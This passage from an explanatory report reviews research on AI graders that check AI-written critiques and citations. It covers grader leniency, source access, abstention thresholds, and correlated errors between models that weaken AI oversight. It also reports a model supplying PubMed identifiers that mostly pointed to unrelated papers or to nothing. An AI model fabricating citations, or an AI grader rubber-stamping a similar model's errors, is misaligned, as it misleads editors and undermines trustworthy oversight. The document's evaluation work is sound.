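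That is encouraging, though the experiment used a paper designed to make the correction obvious, and an author's reply may be persuasive without containing new evidence. The grader should record the verdict before and after the reply, along with the document that changed it.

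## Can another AI system do the grading?

Experts needed at least 25 minutes per claim to check DeepFact's research reports, which is more time than most people who want a critique graded can spend. An AI grader needs far less expert time and can do much of the grading if it has the right documents, but its mistakes tend to lean in one direction. Some graders reject claims that their sources support, while others accept claims that their sources don't support. The difference matters a great deal when the claims are accusations of error.

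### What the grader has to read

A user asked a chatbot for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The chatbot retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showed this answer to an AI grader three times without the passages, and the grader found nothing wrong each time. The answer was fluent and declined to guess, as a careful system should when information is missing. When the grader also had the passages, it flagged the answer, because the first passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

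Nobody, however skilled, could have found this mistake by reading only the answer. The same is true of a critique, because a claim such as "neither reference supports this figure" sounds just as plausible when it is false.

The example comes from a larger experiment in which Kumar and colleagues kept the model, prompt and scoring fixed and changed only whether the grader had the source material. One of their measures is

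balanced accuracy = (share of faulty items flagged + share of sound items left alone) / 2

On a collection of claims called LLM-AggreFact, where guessing scores 0.5, three AI graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the source made far more difference than the choice of grader, even though the most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

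Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the numerical threshold they had set. That is a bigger problem for the cybernetic theory behind the predictions than for this result, which was large for all three graders.

Substitutes for the source did badly. On news summaries, the grader did no better with only a correct reference summary than with nothing (0.552 against 0.565). Adding that summary to the original article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article alone, perhaps because the grader treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. So a grader checking the reference for *Terraria*'s sales should get the Shacknews piece without KitGuru's figure.

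With only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims, the grader found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the source lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. These results are encouraging for checking a single figure or date, but they probably don't extend to complaints that a long article "never mentions" something, because the sentence that refutes the complaint could be anywhere.

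Giving the grader the requirements for the answer reduced false alarms by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than any other input did. For a Wikipedia entry, these requirements would include the editors' rules. For example, a grader would need the instructions for *Terraria*'s summary box to determine that executive producers don't belong there.

Kumar and colleagues also tried grading with a small model that, unlike a chatbot, only checks whether one text follows from another. When given the source, it found about as many errors as the AI grader and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But its performance on summaries was close to chance (0.522), because summaries paraphrase their sources. Critiques also paraphrase their sources, so this model would be a risky choice for grading them.

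Citations need a separate lookup because wrong ones look as credible as right ones. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, asked AI models about rare neuromuscular diseases and told them to give an identifier from PubMed, a database of medical papers, for every clinical claim. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 577 identifiers, of which 88 led to papers on neuromuscular disease, 455 to real papers in unrelated fields, and 34 to nothing.

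Ahmed and colleagues report that AI graders without access to such a lookup rated fabricated citations as valid. Three neurologists rated the researchers' own system, which takes its citations from a checked database, 0.67 to 1.65 points higher for verifiability than the alternatives, but the AI graders missed the difference. Though the researchers had an interest in that result, it is plausible, because a grader that can't look up a citation can only judge whether it seems right. It makes sense to have a program run the existence test first and pass the results to the grader.

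### How well AI graders match people

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found that an AI grader given the evidence was too lenient. They studied a test of AI systems that write cited answers to computer-science questions. The test uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the citations fully support each claim. Fifteen researchers checked 80 of the claims, with instructions to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources backed every aspect of it.

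The researchers agreed with the AI grader on 69% of the claims. In 85% of the disagreements, the AI had accepted a claim that the researcher did not consider fully supported. If the researchers were right, the AI's figure for the share of fully supported claims was about 20 percentage points too high. Unclear writing caused some of the disagreement. The researchers often found claims from one of the systems, Elicit, confusing, and excluding its claims raised agreement to 75%.

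The AI grader in the study of Nature-family papers was lenient too, but not all AI graders are.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI graders on one long report covering 25 topics, after deliberately corrupting about 60% of its claims. For example, one claim called the Taylor series a *finite* sum, although the calculus textbook it cited describes an infinite one. The graders judged 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. On whether the page supported the claim, the graders' agreement with the final labels, corrected for chance (kappa), ranged from 0.580 to 0.701. The most expensive grader cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences in their F1 scores on this question could be due to chance.

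These graders were good at catching corrupted claims, rejecting about 86% of the most subtly altered ones and nearly all of the more obvious ones. They did worse on claims that the cited page supported, rejecting between 18% and 47% of them, depending on the model.

Two of the graders had almost the same kappa but very different error rates, so kappa alone doesn't show which kind of mistake a grader tends to make. The published rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini (kappa 0.580) accepted 14% of the unsupported claims and rejected 18% of the supported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B (kappa 0.590) accepted only 2% of the unsupported claims but rejected 47% of the supported ones.

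An AI grader can also recognise that something is wrong with a citation without identifying what. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent drafts a legal answer and another checks each claim against the passage it cites. The checker labels the claim supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited. Two law-trained collaborators labelled 148 of the claims without seeing the checker's labels. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.846 between the two people but only 0.275 between the checker and the people.

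The checker does better if the last three labels are merged into "needs attention". Qian and colleagues report that 80% of the claims it flagged needed attention and that it flagged 88% of those that did, for an F1 of 0.84. But a checker that flagged everything would have scored only slightly lower, at 0.80, because two-thirds of the claims needed attention. The rates also imply that the checker flagged 19 of the 43 claims that both people considered supported. That proportion is inflated because the sample contains equal numbers of the checker's four labels, so the checker had flagged three-quarters of it.

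The clearest example of a grader being too strict comes from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), in which Amatya, Setty and colleagues tested VeriScore on factual claims in chatbot answers. VeriScore splits an answer into claims and compares each with ten web search results. Two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed with each other, 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts were right, but only 65% of its "unsupported" verdicts were.

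### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from the mix of claims. The table compares three of the studies, with "not supported" covering every verdict other than "supported". Most of its figures are calculated from published rates.

| Grader and material | Claims that were really supported | "Supported" verdicts that were right | "Not supported" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
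| VeriScore, chatbot answers | about 72% | 97% | 65% |
| GANDR's checker, legal answers | 33% | 69% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, corrupted report | 18% | 57% | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, corrupted report | 18% | 84% | 90% |

A grader that wrongly rejects even a modest share of sound claims will give many false "not supported" verdicts when most claims are sound, but very few when most are unsound. VeriScore's figures imply that it rejected about 20% of the supported claims and accepted about 6% of the unsupported ones. At those rates on the corrupted report, about 95% of its "not supported" verdicts would be right, instead of 65%, but only about three-quarters of its "supported" verdicts would be, instead of 97%. So the table's 65% for VeriScore and 95% for GPT-5.4-mini don't show that VeriScore is worse at spotting unsupported claims.

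Published articles are probably closer to the top row than to the bottom ones, because most of their sentences are sound. But a grader sees only the sentences that the critic has attacked, and the share of those that are sound depends on how good the critic is.

The labels explain some of the rest. In one GANDR example, an answer said that either party to a contract could terminate it for material breach. The cited clause mentioned breach but not "either party", and the checker labeled the claim partially supported. Two careful readers could easily disagree about that label even if they agreed that the clause doesn't fully support the claim. Under the rule Hwang and colleagues used, the claim would count as not fully supported, and a grader who accepted it despite the missing detail would look lenient.

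A generous definition of agreement can also make a result look much better. Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims from their system with the abstracts of the cited papers. Their summary reports 99% agreement on claim support, but that figure includes every claim the abstract did not contradict. The abstract directly supported only 53% of the claims. Another 46% were on the right topic, but the abstract didn't state them.

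Unclear instructions have a similar effect. Leung and colleagues also asked their graders whether each cited page was relevant to its claim. Kappa fell as low as 0.322 for one model, even though relevance sounds easier to judge than support. The instructions asked whether the page provided "supporting information", so some graders marked a page on the right topic as irrelevant because it contradicted the claim.

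A grader's verdict on a claim can change with the text it has access to. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographical claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers. The Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one when the search finds no evidence for it, so a poor search makes VeriScore look strict.

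In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the researchers read excerpts that the systems under test had supplied. Anyone who grades a critique from its quotations likewise sees only what the critic chose to quote. For example, a critic quoting the source on Pelješac's roads could have left out "for vehicular traffic" without misquoting anything.

The human labels also differ in quality. For the corrupted report, six AI graders voted first, and a person then reviewed their decisions. On the 115 support decisions where the six disagreed, each grader matched the person's final label only 43% to 67% of the time. Where they all agreed, the reviewer saw their verdict before confirming it. The studies of AI suggestions showed that seeing an AI's label first can pull human labels towards it. Two of the eight models in the test, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had also voted on the labels, and each came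 first on one of the two questions. Leung and colleagues say that this overlap doesn't drive their findings, but labels made without those two models would have been more convincing.

The four people who labelled the GANDR and VeriScore claims did not see the AI's verdicts first, but they were all involved in the projects. The results also leave out the claims on which each project's two labellers disagreed, 11.5% for GANDR and 22% for VeriScore. Those are presumably the hardest claims, so the AI graders would probably have done worse on the full set.

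Hwang and colleagues don't report how often two researchers agreed on the 80 claims. If it was around 78%, as it was for the VeriScore labellers, then 69% agreement with the AI isn't far below the agreement between two people. More expertise may not raise agreement with the AI. Elsewhere in the study, specialists compared pairs of AI-written reports for how well the citations supported the claims. They agreed with the AI on 63% of pairs when the question was near their field and 53% when they had written the question themselves. The difference could be chance, since there were only 60 and 75 pairs, but Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well expect more from a citation.

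Several of these graders are older or smaller than the leading models, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Even with a better model, someone still has to decide how much missing detail is acceptable.

### When the claims are accusations

A grader can uphold a false criticism by checking the article too strictly or the critique too leniently, and it can reject a correct criticism by doing the opposite.

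Choosing a strict grader to be safe will let more false complaints about citations through. To check ChatGPT's complaint about *Terraria*'s references, the grader compares the article's sentence with the article's source, and if it is too strict, it wrongly answers "not supported" and upholds a false accusation. Being too lenient causes this error when the grader checks what ChatGPT said about the French paper on the quelea, because there it compares the critic's sentence with the critic's source, and a wrong answer of "supported" upholds the false accusation.

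Upholding a false criticism is usually a worse mistake than rejecting a correct one. Either mistake can leave one error in the article, but an editor will trust a criticism that a grader has upheld, and later readers have less reason to check the new text. An error that the grader missed may still turn up in the next critique. Upholding a correct criticism is also worth a little less than it appears, because the critic's proposed correction may be wrong. There are exceptions, such as articles about drug doses, where it would be reasonable to investigate every suspicion, however weak.

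Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when a system acts on bad complaints. A language model wrote answers to meet a list of requirements, then revised them in response to a grader's report. Before revision, the answers met 84% of the requirements. When the grader wasn't given the requirements, revision lowered this to 70%, and further rounds lowered it more. Revising without a report raised it to 87%, and revising from an accurate list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%. Bad complaints were therefore worse than none on this task, and they also did harm on question answering, although on arithmetic the loss was small enough to be noise. The danger is presumably smaller when a person decides what to change, because most editors are less likely than the model to accept a bad complaint.

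The risk also depends on how often the critic is right. Suppose a critic makes 100 complaints about citations and half are right. A grader with VeriScore's error rates would uphold 47 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so about 18% of the upheld complaints would be wrong. If only 20 of the 100 were right, the grader would uphold about 19 right ones and 16 wrong ones, so nearly half of the upheld complaints would be wrong.

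A "supported" verdict is easier to check than a "not supported" one, because the grader can quote the supporting passage and a person can read it in a few seconds. If the source does not support the claim, there may be nothing to quote, so it seems best to have a person open the source whenever a "not supported" verdict would uphold a complaint about a citation. Requiring the grader to cite evidence also helps. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and made the grader cite one for each fault it alleged, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

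These graders have more difficulty with claims that something is missing from a document. One of the legal answers that GANDR checked included the claim that an agreement did not address ownership of intellectual property, and cited a clause about revenue sharing. GANDR marked the claim unsupported because the clause was about something else, although no single clause could have supported it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't handle such claims properly. To check a claim like this, an AI grader needs the complete document and an instruction to look for a counterexample.

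### Graders that search or abstain

An AI grader doesn't have to give a verdict on everything. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a grader that can decline to judge.

1. It judges whether an answer is correct from what it learned in training. If its uncertainty is below a threshold, *t*₁, the verdict stands.
2. Otherwise, it searches the web, reads the top three results and judges again. If its uncertainty is now below a second threshold, *t*₂, the new verdict stands.
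3. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains and refers the case to a person.

Uncertainty here means the entropy of the verdict. If the model gives "true" a probability of *p* and "false" the remainder, entropy is

−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

This is highest when *p* is one half and close to zero when the model strongly favours either verdict.

Badshah and colleagues choose the thresholds using answers with known labels. They try many pairs of thresholds and count how many verdicts the grader would give with each pair and how many would be wrong. From these counts, they calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with 95% confidence. They then pick the pair that yields the most verdicts while keeping this limit at or below a target, such as 20%.

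The limit is stricter than the observed error rate, especially in small samples. Even a grader that made no mistakes would need 59 verdicts with known labels to meet a 5% target, because a grader that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 59 in a row right. Bayer's table has only 56 verdicts.

The tests used four sets of short trivia and general-knowledge questions, with four small open models as graders and two models supplying the answers. In all 32 combinations, the average error rate stayed at or below the target. Searching let the graders decide many more cases. With a target error rate of 20%, one grader went from deciding 7% of answers in one set to deciding 82%, and another went from 40% to 85%. The weakest grader went from 4% to 100% on one set but only from 1% to 14% on another.

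A 20% error rate is high for someone deciding whether to change a published article. With a 5% target error rate, no grader gave a verdict on more than 21% of the answers, and in most combinations the figure was 2% or less. Stronger models would presumably give verdicts on more answers, but the paper doesn't test any.

For 14% to 29% of the answers, the grader became less certain after reading the search results, which is why the second threshold is needed. The results also change over time. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches on two of the question sets about three months later, many of the pages were different, but the old thresholds still kept the error rates below the targets.

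The guarantee has limits. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method picks the best of many pairs, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. Badshah and colleagues give a more cautious version that corrects for this. The "known" labels for the main results came from another AI model, which compared each answer with a reference answer. The proof also assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set the thresholds, so thresholds set on trivia questions would be of little use for critiques of research papers.

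Grading critiques would require some changes. In the second step, the grader should open the disputed source before searching the web. The error target should also apply separately to the criticisms the grader upholds. Badshah and colleagues control the error rate over all verdicts, so a grader that rejected 80 criticisms and upheld 20 could meet a 20% target even if every criticism it upheld was false.

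The method also requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial systems don't provide. A user of such a system could ask for the same verdict several times and count how often it changes. This is a cruder measure of uncertainty, but a threshold set on labelled criticisms would still be better than a guessed one.

Badshah and colleagues left out the last part of their design, in which a person decides the cases the grader abstained on. Those cases will tend to be difficult, so a person who works only on them will probably be wrong more often and take longer per case than the figures for ordinary claims suggest.

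## What happens when the grader makes the same mistakes as the critic?

In a hypothetical example, an AI critic makes 100 criticisms of an article and 70 of them are right, so its true precision is 70%. The grader accepts all 70. If it also accepts 20% of the 30 wrong ones, it accepts 76 in total and reports a precision of 76%. A grader that learned many of the same falsehoods as the critic might accept 60% of the wrong ones, and would then report 88%.

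Suppose someone had measured the second grader on a less similar critic and found that it accepted 20% of the wrong criticisms. The correction for a fallible grader would then hardly help, because it would only lower 88% to 85%.

Shared mistakes can also inflate the critic's recall when an AI grader writes the list of errors the critic should have found, because the list will leave out the errors both missed.

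### How often AI systems share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards to compare hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

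Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also tend to pick the same ones. Part of the 60% may therefore reflect the questions more than the models. This matters little when choosing a grader, since a grader that makes the same mistake as the critic will miss the error whatever the cause.

Kim and colleagues also found that the more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors matched, even when they came from different companies. They then used the best model from each of several companies as a grader, counting another model's answer as right if it matched the grader's own. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers it had also given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers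 wrong when its own answer was wrong. So a grader that relies on memory may also reject some of a stronger critic's best points.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency with written answers. Nine AI graders marked answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without an answer key. The models also took a multiple-choice version of the test, which showed how accurate each one was and how similar its answers were to each grader's. The paper measures similarity with a variant of kappa that accounts for how often two models with those accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated.

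Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between marks and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across graders, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This can put models in the wrong order. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

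A second AI grader may repeat the first one's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a cheap model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. On the errors Jev was most confident about, three ordinary language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated those errors. Some of these may not be real errors, because the tasks included rating scales, and the human raters may have followed conventions that the models weren't given.

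These studies used test questions and ratings, not critiques of articles, so it is uncertain how large the effect is for critiques. In the study of Nature-family papers, the AI grader rated GPT-5.2 far more generously than the scientists did, but Gemini 3.0 Pro barely more generously. Shared errors could explain this difference, but so could a preference for GPT-5.2's writing style.

### Why ten graders can be worth three or four

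Researchers often try to correct for one grader's mistakes by taking a majority vote among several. This works best when the graders are wrong about different criticisms. An evaluator can measure whether they are by scoring each wrong verdict 1 and each right verdict 0, then calculating the correlation, *r*, between two graders' scores. Two graders who are each wrong 20% of the time would both be wrong on 4% of criticisms if their errors were unrelated. With an *r* of 0.21, they would both be wrong on 7.4%.

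The effective number of graders is the number of independent graders whose average error rate would vary as much, by chance, as that of the real panel. Let *σ*² be the variance of one grader's errors, and suppose that every pair of graders has the same correlation. The variance of the sum of *n* graders' errors is

*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*²

The first term comes from the graders individually and the second from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

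*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For *m* independent graders, the variance of the average is *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With ten graders and an *r* of 0.21, *m* is 10/2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more graders of the same kind soon stops helping, because *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is 4.8.

These figures come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The ten graders were five small open models, each used with two prompts, and they picked the better of two chatbot answers. Three leading models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were far more accurate, at 92% on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent graders.

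*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to checking a source. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. In a simulation where the models had the same individual error rates but made their mistakes independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

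All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, only around 0.02% would have been wrong. So an editor shouldn't treat a criticism as settled just because every AI grader upheld it.

Many of Kohli's sentence pairs were ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people chose, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

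The effective number measures the graders' independence, not their accuracy. Ten graders who tossed coins would have an effective number of ten. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, and the majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three leading models had an effective number of only 1.4, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better than the three leading models (71.3% against 68.0%). It makes sense to choose a panel by its accuracy on cases with known answers, and to use the effective number to decide how much weight to give its agreement.

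Ten graders who each judge the same 100 criticisms produce 1,000 verdicts, but the sample is still only 100 criticisms. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, the difference between two systems looked statistically significant when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each item once.

### Where the shared errors come from

One cause of shared mistakes is training data. Two models trained on much the same text will have learned some of the same falsehoods, and giving the grader a source may not be enough to override them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*. They gave AI graders a question, an answer and an answer key, and told them to mark the answer against the key. Then they replaced the key with a different, wrong answer. A grader that follows instructions should do equally well with either key.

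When Lee and colleagues replaced the answer key for science questions with random answers of the same type, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It usually erred by rejecting answers that matched the new key. With more plausible wrong keys, accuracy fell by 22 points. When the new keys matched a grader's own wrong answers, the graders did almost as well as with the original keys. They could evidently follow the instructions, but what they had learned in training was overriding the key in the other tests.

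This problem may have mostly disappeared in newer models. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets of questions. *Task Matters* (2025) found the same tendency in GPT-4o in a check of 50 examples. It suggests the problem may be getting worse, because GPT-5.2 did badly on a related test of conflicts between a model's memory and a supplied text. But that test didn't use GPT-5.2 as a grader, so the direct result for GPT-5 seems to be better evidence.

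An AI grader may also favour text that resembles its own. Earlier studies cited by both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that models rate their own writing too highly. Style can't explain the result from the multiple-choice leaderboards, because those involved no writing to judge. Shared mistakes alone can make a grader look biased towards related models. To test whether style affects the grading of a set of critiques, someone could reword all the criticisms in a uniform style and grade them again. If the grader then accepts fewer of the wrong ones, style was part of the problem.

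Other shared errors come mostly from the sources, not the model. A critic and a grader that run similar searches will often find the same pages, and those pages may be wrong. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found a chatbot citing fake news articles as evidence for a false claim. A grader that followed those links would have found articles supporting the claim.

The critic and the grader may also be unable to open the same source, such as a paywalled journal article or the offline book that refuted ChatGPT's criticism of the Siege of Tunis entry. Replacing the grader with a better model doesn't help then, but giving it a copy of the source might.

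A grader can also make the same mistake as the critic because both use the same software to read web pages. ChatGPT complained about a blank cost line in the entry on 70 Pine Street, and Bayer rejected the complaint. A second AI system that fetched the entry with the same software would probably have upheld it.

### Events after the training data ends

Models also make the same mistakes about recent events, because their training data stops before the events happened. In early January 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When *Wired* asked several AI systems about it within hours, ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also denied it and suggested that any reports of the capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) gives both answers.

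These were replies to a question, but the same thing could happen with a critique of an article. Suppose ChatGPT had read an accurate news report that morning and listed Maduro's capture as an error. If Perplexity had then graded that criticism using the same outdated information, it would have wrongly upheld the criticism.

ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini made a similar mistake in 2025. When public broadcasters asked them who the pope was, a few weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded Francis, all three answered "Francis", according to The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says*. The question was one of many in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested AI assistants on the news. An editor who asked all three assistants would have received the same wrong answer each time.

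This problem dates back to early attempts to fact-check with chatbots. In PolitiFact's *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, ChatGPT misjudged a claim about the RESTRICT Act, an American bill, because its training data ended in September 2021 and did not include the bill.

Chatbots can now search the web, so old training data no longer fully explains mistakes like this. CJR reports that researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question about Maduro to ChatGPT on 5 January, two days after the raid, and got the right answer because this time it searched. They attribute the earlier mistake to the software that decides when to search. They could be right, although there was also much more coverage to find by then. According to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's system got it right on the first day.

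Shared errors about recent facts may be among the easier ones to fix, as long as the grader has a current source. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had language models check claims in AI-written news reports and found that the models were worse at judging changing information than fixed information. But in the experiment with altered answer keys, graders were more likely to follow the key when the question concerned a fast-changing fact. The models had probably learned less about such facts, which would explain both results. That makes a grader less reliable on its own but more likely to accept a source it is given. It therefore seems sensible to give the grader the article's publication date and today's date, and to require a search for any claim about something recent instead of letting the software decide whether to search.

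### Using a different model

The evidence suggests that the most common advice, choosing a grader from a different company, helps only a little. In Kohli's study, the error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies, and the highest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

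Using a grader from a different company than the critic's is still worthwhile, because it is easy and avoids the extra inflation that models gave to other models from the same company. It is also better than having one model do both jobs, as in Bianchi and colleagues' checker, where GPT-5 had to filter out its own false alarms. But a verdict from another company's model should not count as independent confirmation.

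Choosing a model of very different ability makes more difference. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the error correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so many of their disagreements with a leading model would be their own mistakes. They might help pick out criticisms that deserve a closer look, but they aren't accurate enough to overrule a better grader.

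Asking the grader to write out its reasoning can make things worse. In Kohli's study, this raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the majority's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. In tests with altered answer keys, it increased GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on science questions from 49 to 66 points when the key was a random answer, but slightly reduced the loss when the key was plausible. A firmer instruction to follow the key worked better, though it only reduced the 49-point loss to 34.

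### Separate searches and hidden reasoning

A grader can avoid some shared errors by finding its own evidence. It would start with the source that the article cites, then search in its own words, and open the critic's links last. There is good evidence that access to the source makes a grader more accurate, and ChatGPT's two answers about Maduro suggest that a search can correct an outdated answer. Kohli's and Hossain and colleagues' studies don't show whether a separate search makes two systems' errors less alike, because their panels judged only the text they were given.

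Searching again may not correct a mistake. After Full Fact published an article debunking a set of AI-generated images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used its fact checks to give the right answer, but two other Gemini models kept giving the wrong one.

Hiding the critic's identity should prevent a grader from favouring a particular name, but it can't remove errors that both systems learned in training. Kim and colleagues' graders saw no names or arguments, because the test only compared the graders' own answers with other models' answers. They still inflated the scores of related models.

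There is a better case for hiding the critic's reasoning from the grader. ChatGPT measured the distance from Tell es-Sakan to the wrong point on the coast. Its arithmetic was correct, so a grader who followed the argument could easily have agreed. A grader who saw only the claim that the site is more than a mile from the sea would have to find the nearest shore, and would probably get the right distance.

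Experiments by Jain and colleagues support this for people, who became less accurate when they saw an AI system's reasoning for a wrong verdict. An AI grader may behave differently, but having it record a provisional verdict before it reads the critic's argument takes little extra work.

### A sample checked by people

To find out how many shared errors remain after these remedies, someone has to check a random sample of the criticisms by hand. The sample must include criticisms on which the critic and the AI grader agree, because their shared errors are among those.

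In the invented example, suppose a person checks all 100 criticisms and finds the 30 wrong ones. One AI grader accepted 6 of the 30 and the other accepted 18. The 95% intervals for these shares are about 10% to 37% and 42% to 75%, so the sample is just large enough to tell the two graders apart. If only 10 of the 100 criticisms were wrong, telling them apart would take a much larger sample. Once we know what share of this critic's wrong criticisms a grader accepts, the usual correction gives the right precision, up to sampling error.

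A grader that accepts a large share of a critic's wrong criticisms may make the same mistakes as the critic, or it may just be lenient. Comparing that share with the share it accepts from an unrelated critic helps distinguish the two. If the grader accepts 60% of the first critic's wrong criticisms and 20% of the unrelated critic's, and both sets are about equally hard to judge, leniency can't be the whole explanation.

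Hidden test items are a poor substitute for this sample. A researcher may invent a false criticism that no AI system would accept, and a grader that rejects it may still accept falsehoods that it and the critic both learned. Wrong criticisms that a real critic has made and a person has already checked make better test items.

Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small sample with trusted labels, and used about 100 such labels to choose between ways of combining graders' votes. They hoped to improve the results by giving less weight to graders with similar errors, but none of their special methods was more accurate than a plain majority vote on eight collections of factual claims. For now, the sample seems more useful for correcting a score and finding the kinds of criticism that people should check than for improving how votes are combined.

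### People share errors too

Human graders are not independent either. Kohli estimated that ten people judging the sentence pairs were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent graders, depending on the set of sentences, while the AI panels were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 on the same sets. Some of the difference may come from human carelessness, since random slips make people's errors less alike without making anyone more accurate.

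People can also share errors because they read the same source. HuffPost's probable mistake about Chris Pratt and *People* magazine would have misled any number of careful graders who checked nothing beyond the page Wikipedia cited.

A human check is much less useful if the checkers ask a chatbot for help, because the chatbot may make the same errors they are supposed to measure. It helps to have at least one person check the sample without AI tools and with access to printed and paywalled sources. That person can check far fewer criticisms in a day than an AI grader, so it makes sense to give them a random selection first, then the criticisms that depend on recent events or on sources the AI systems couldn't open.
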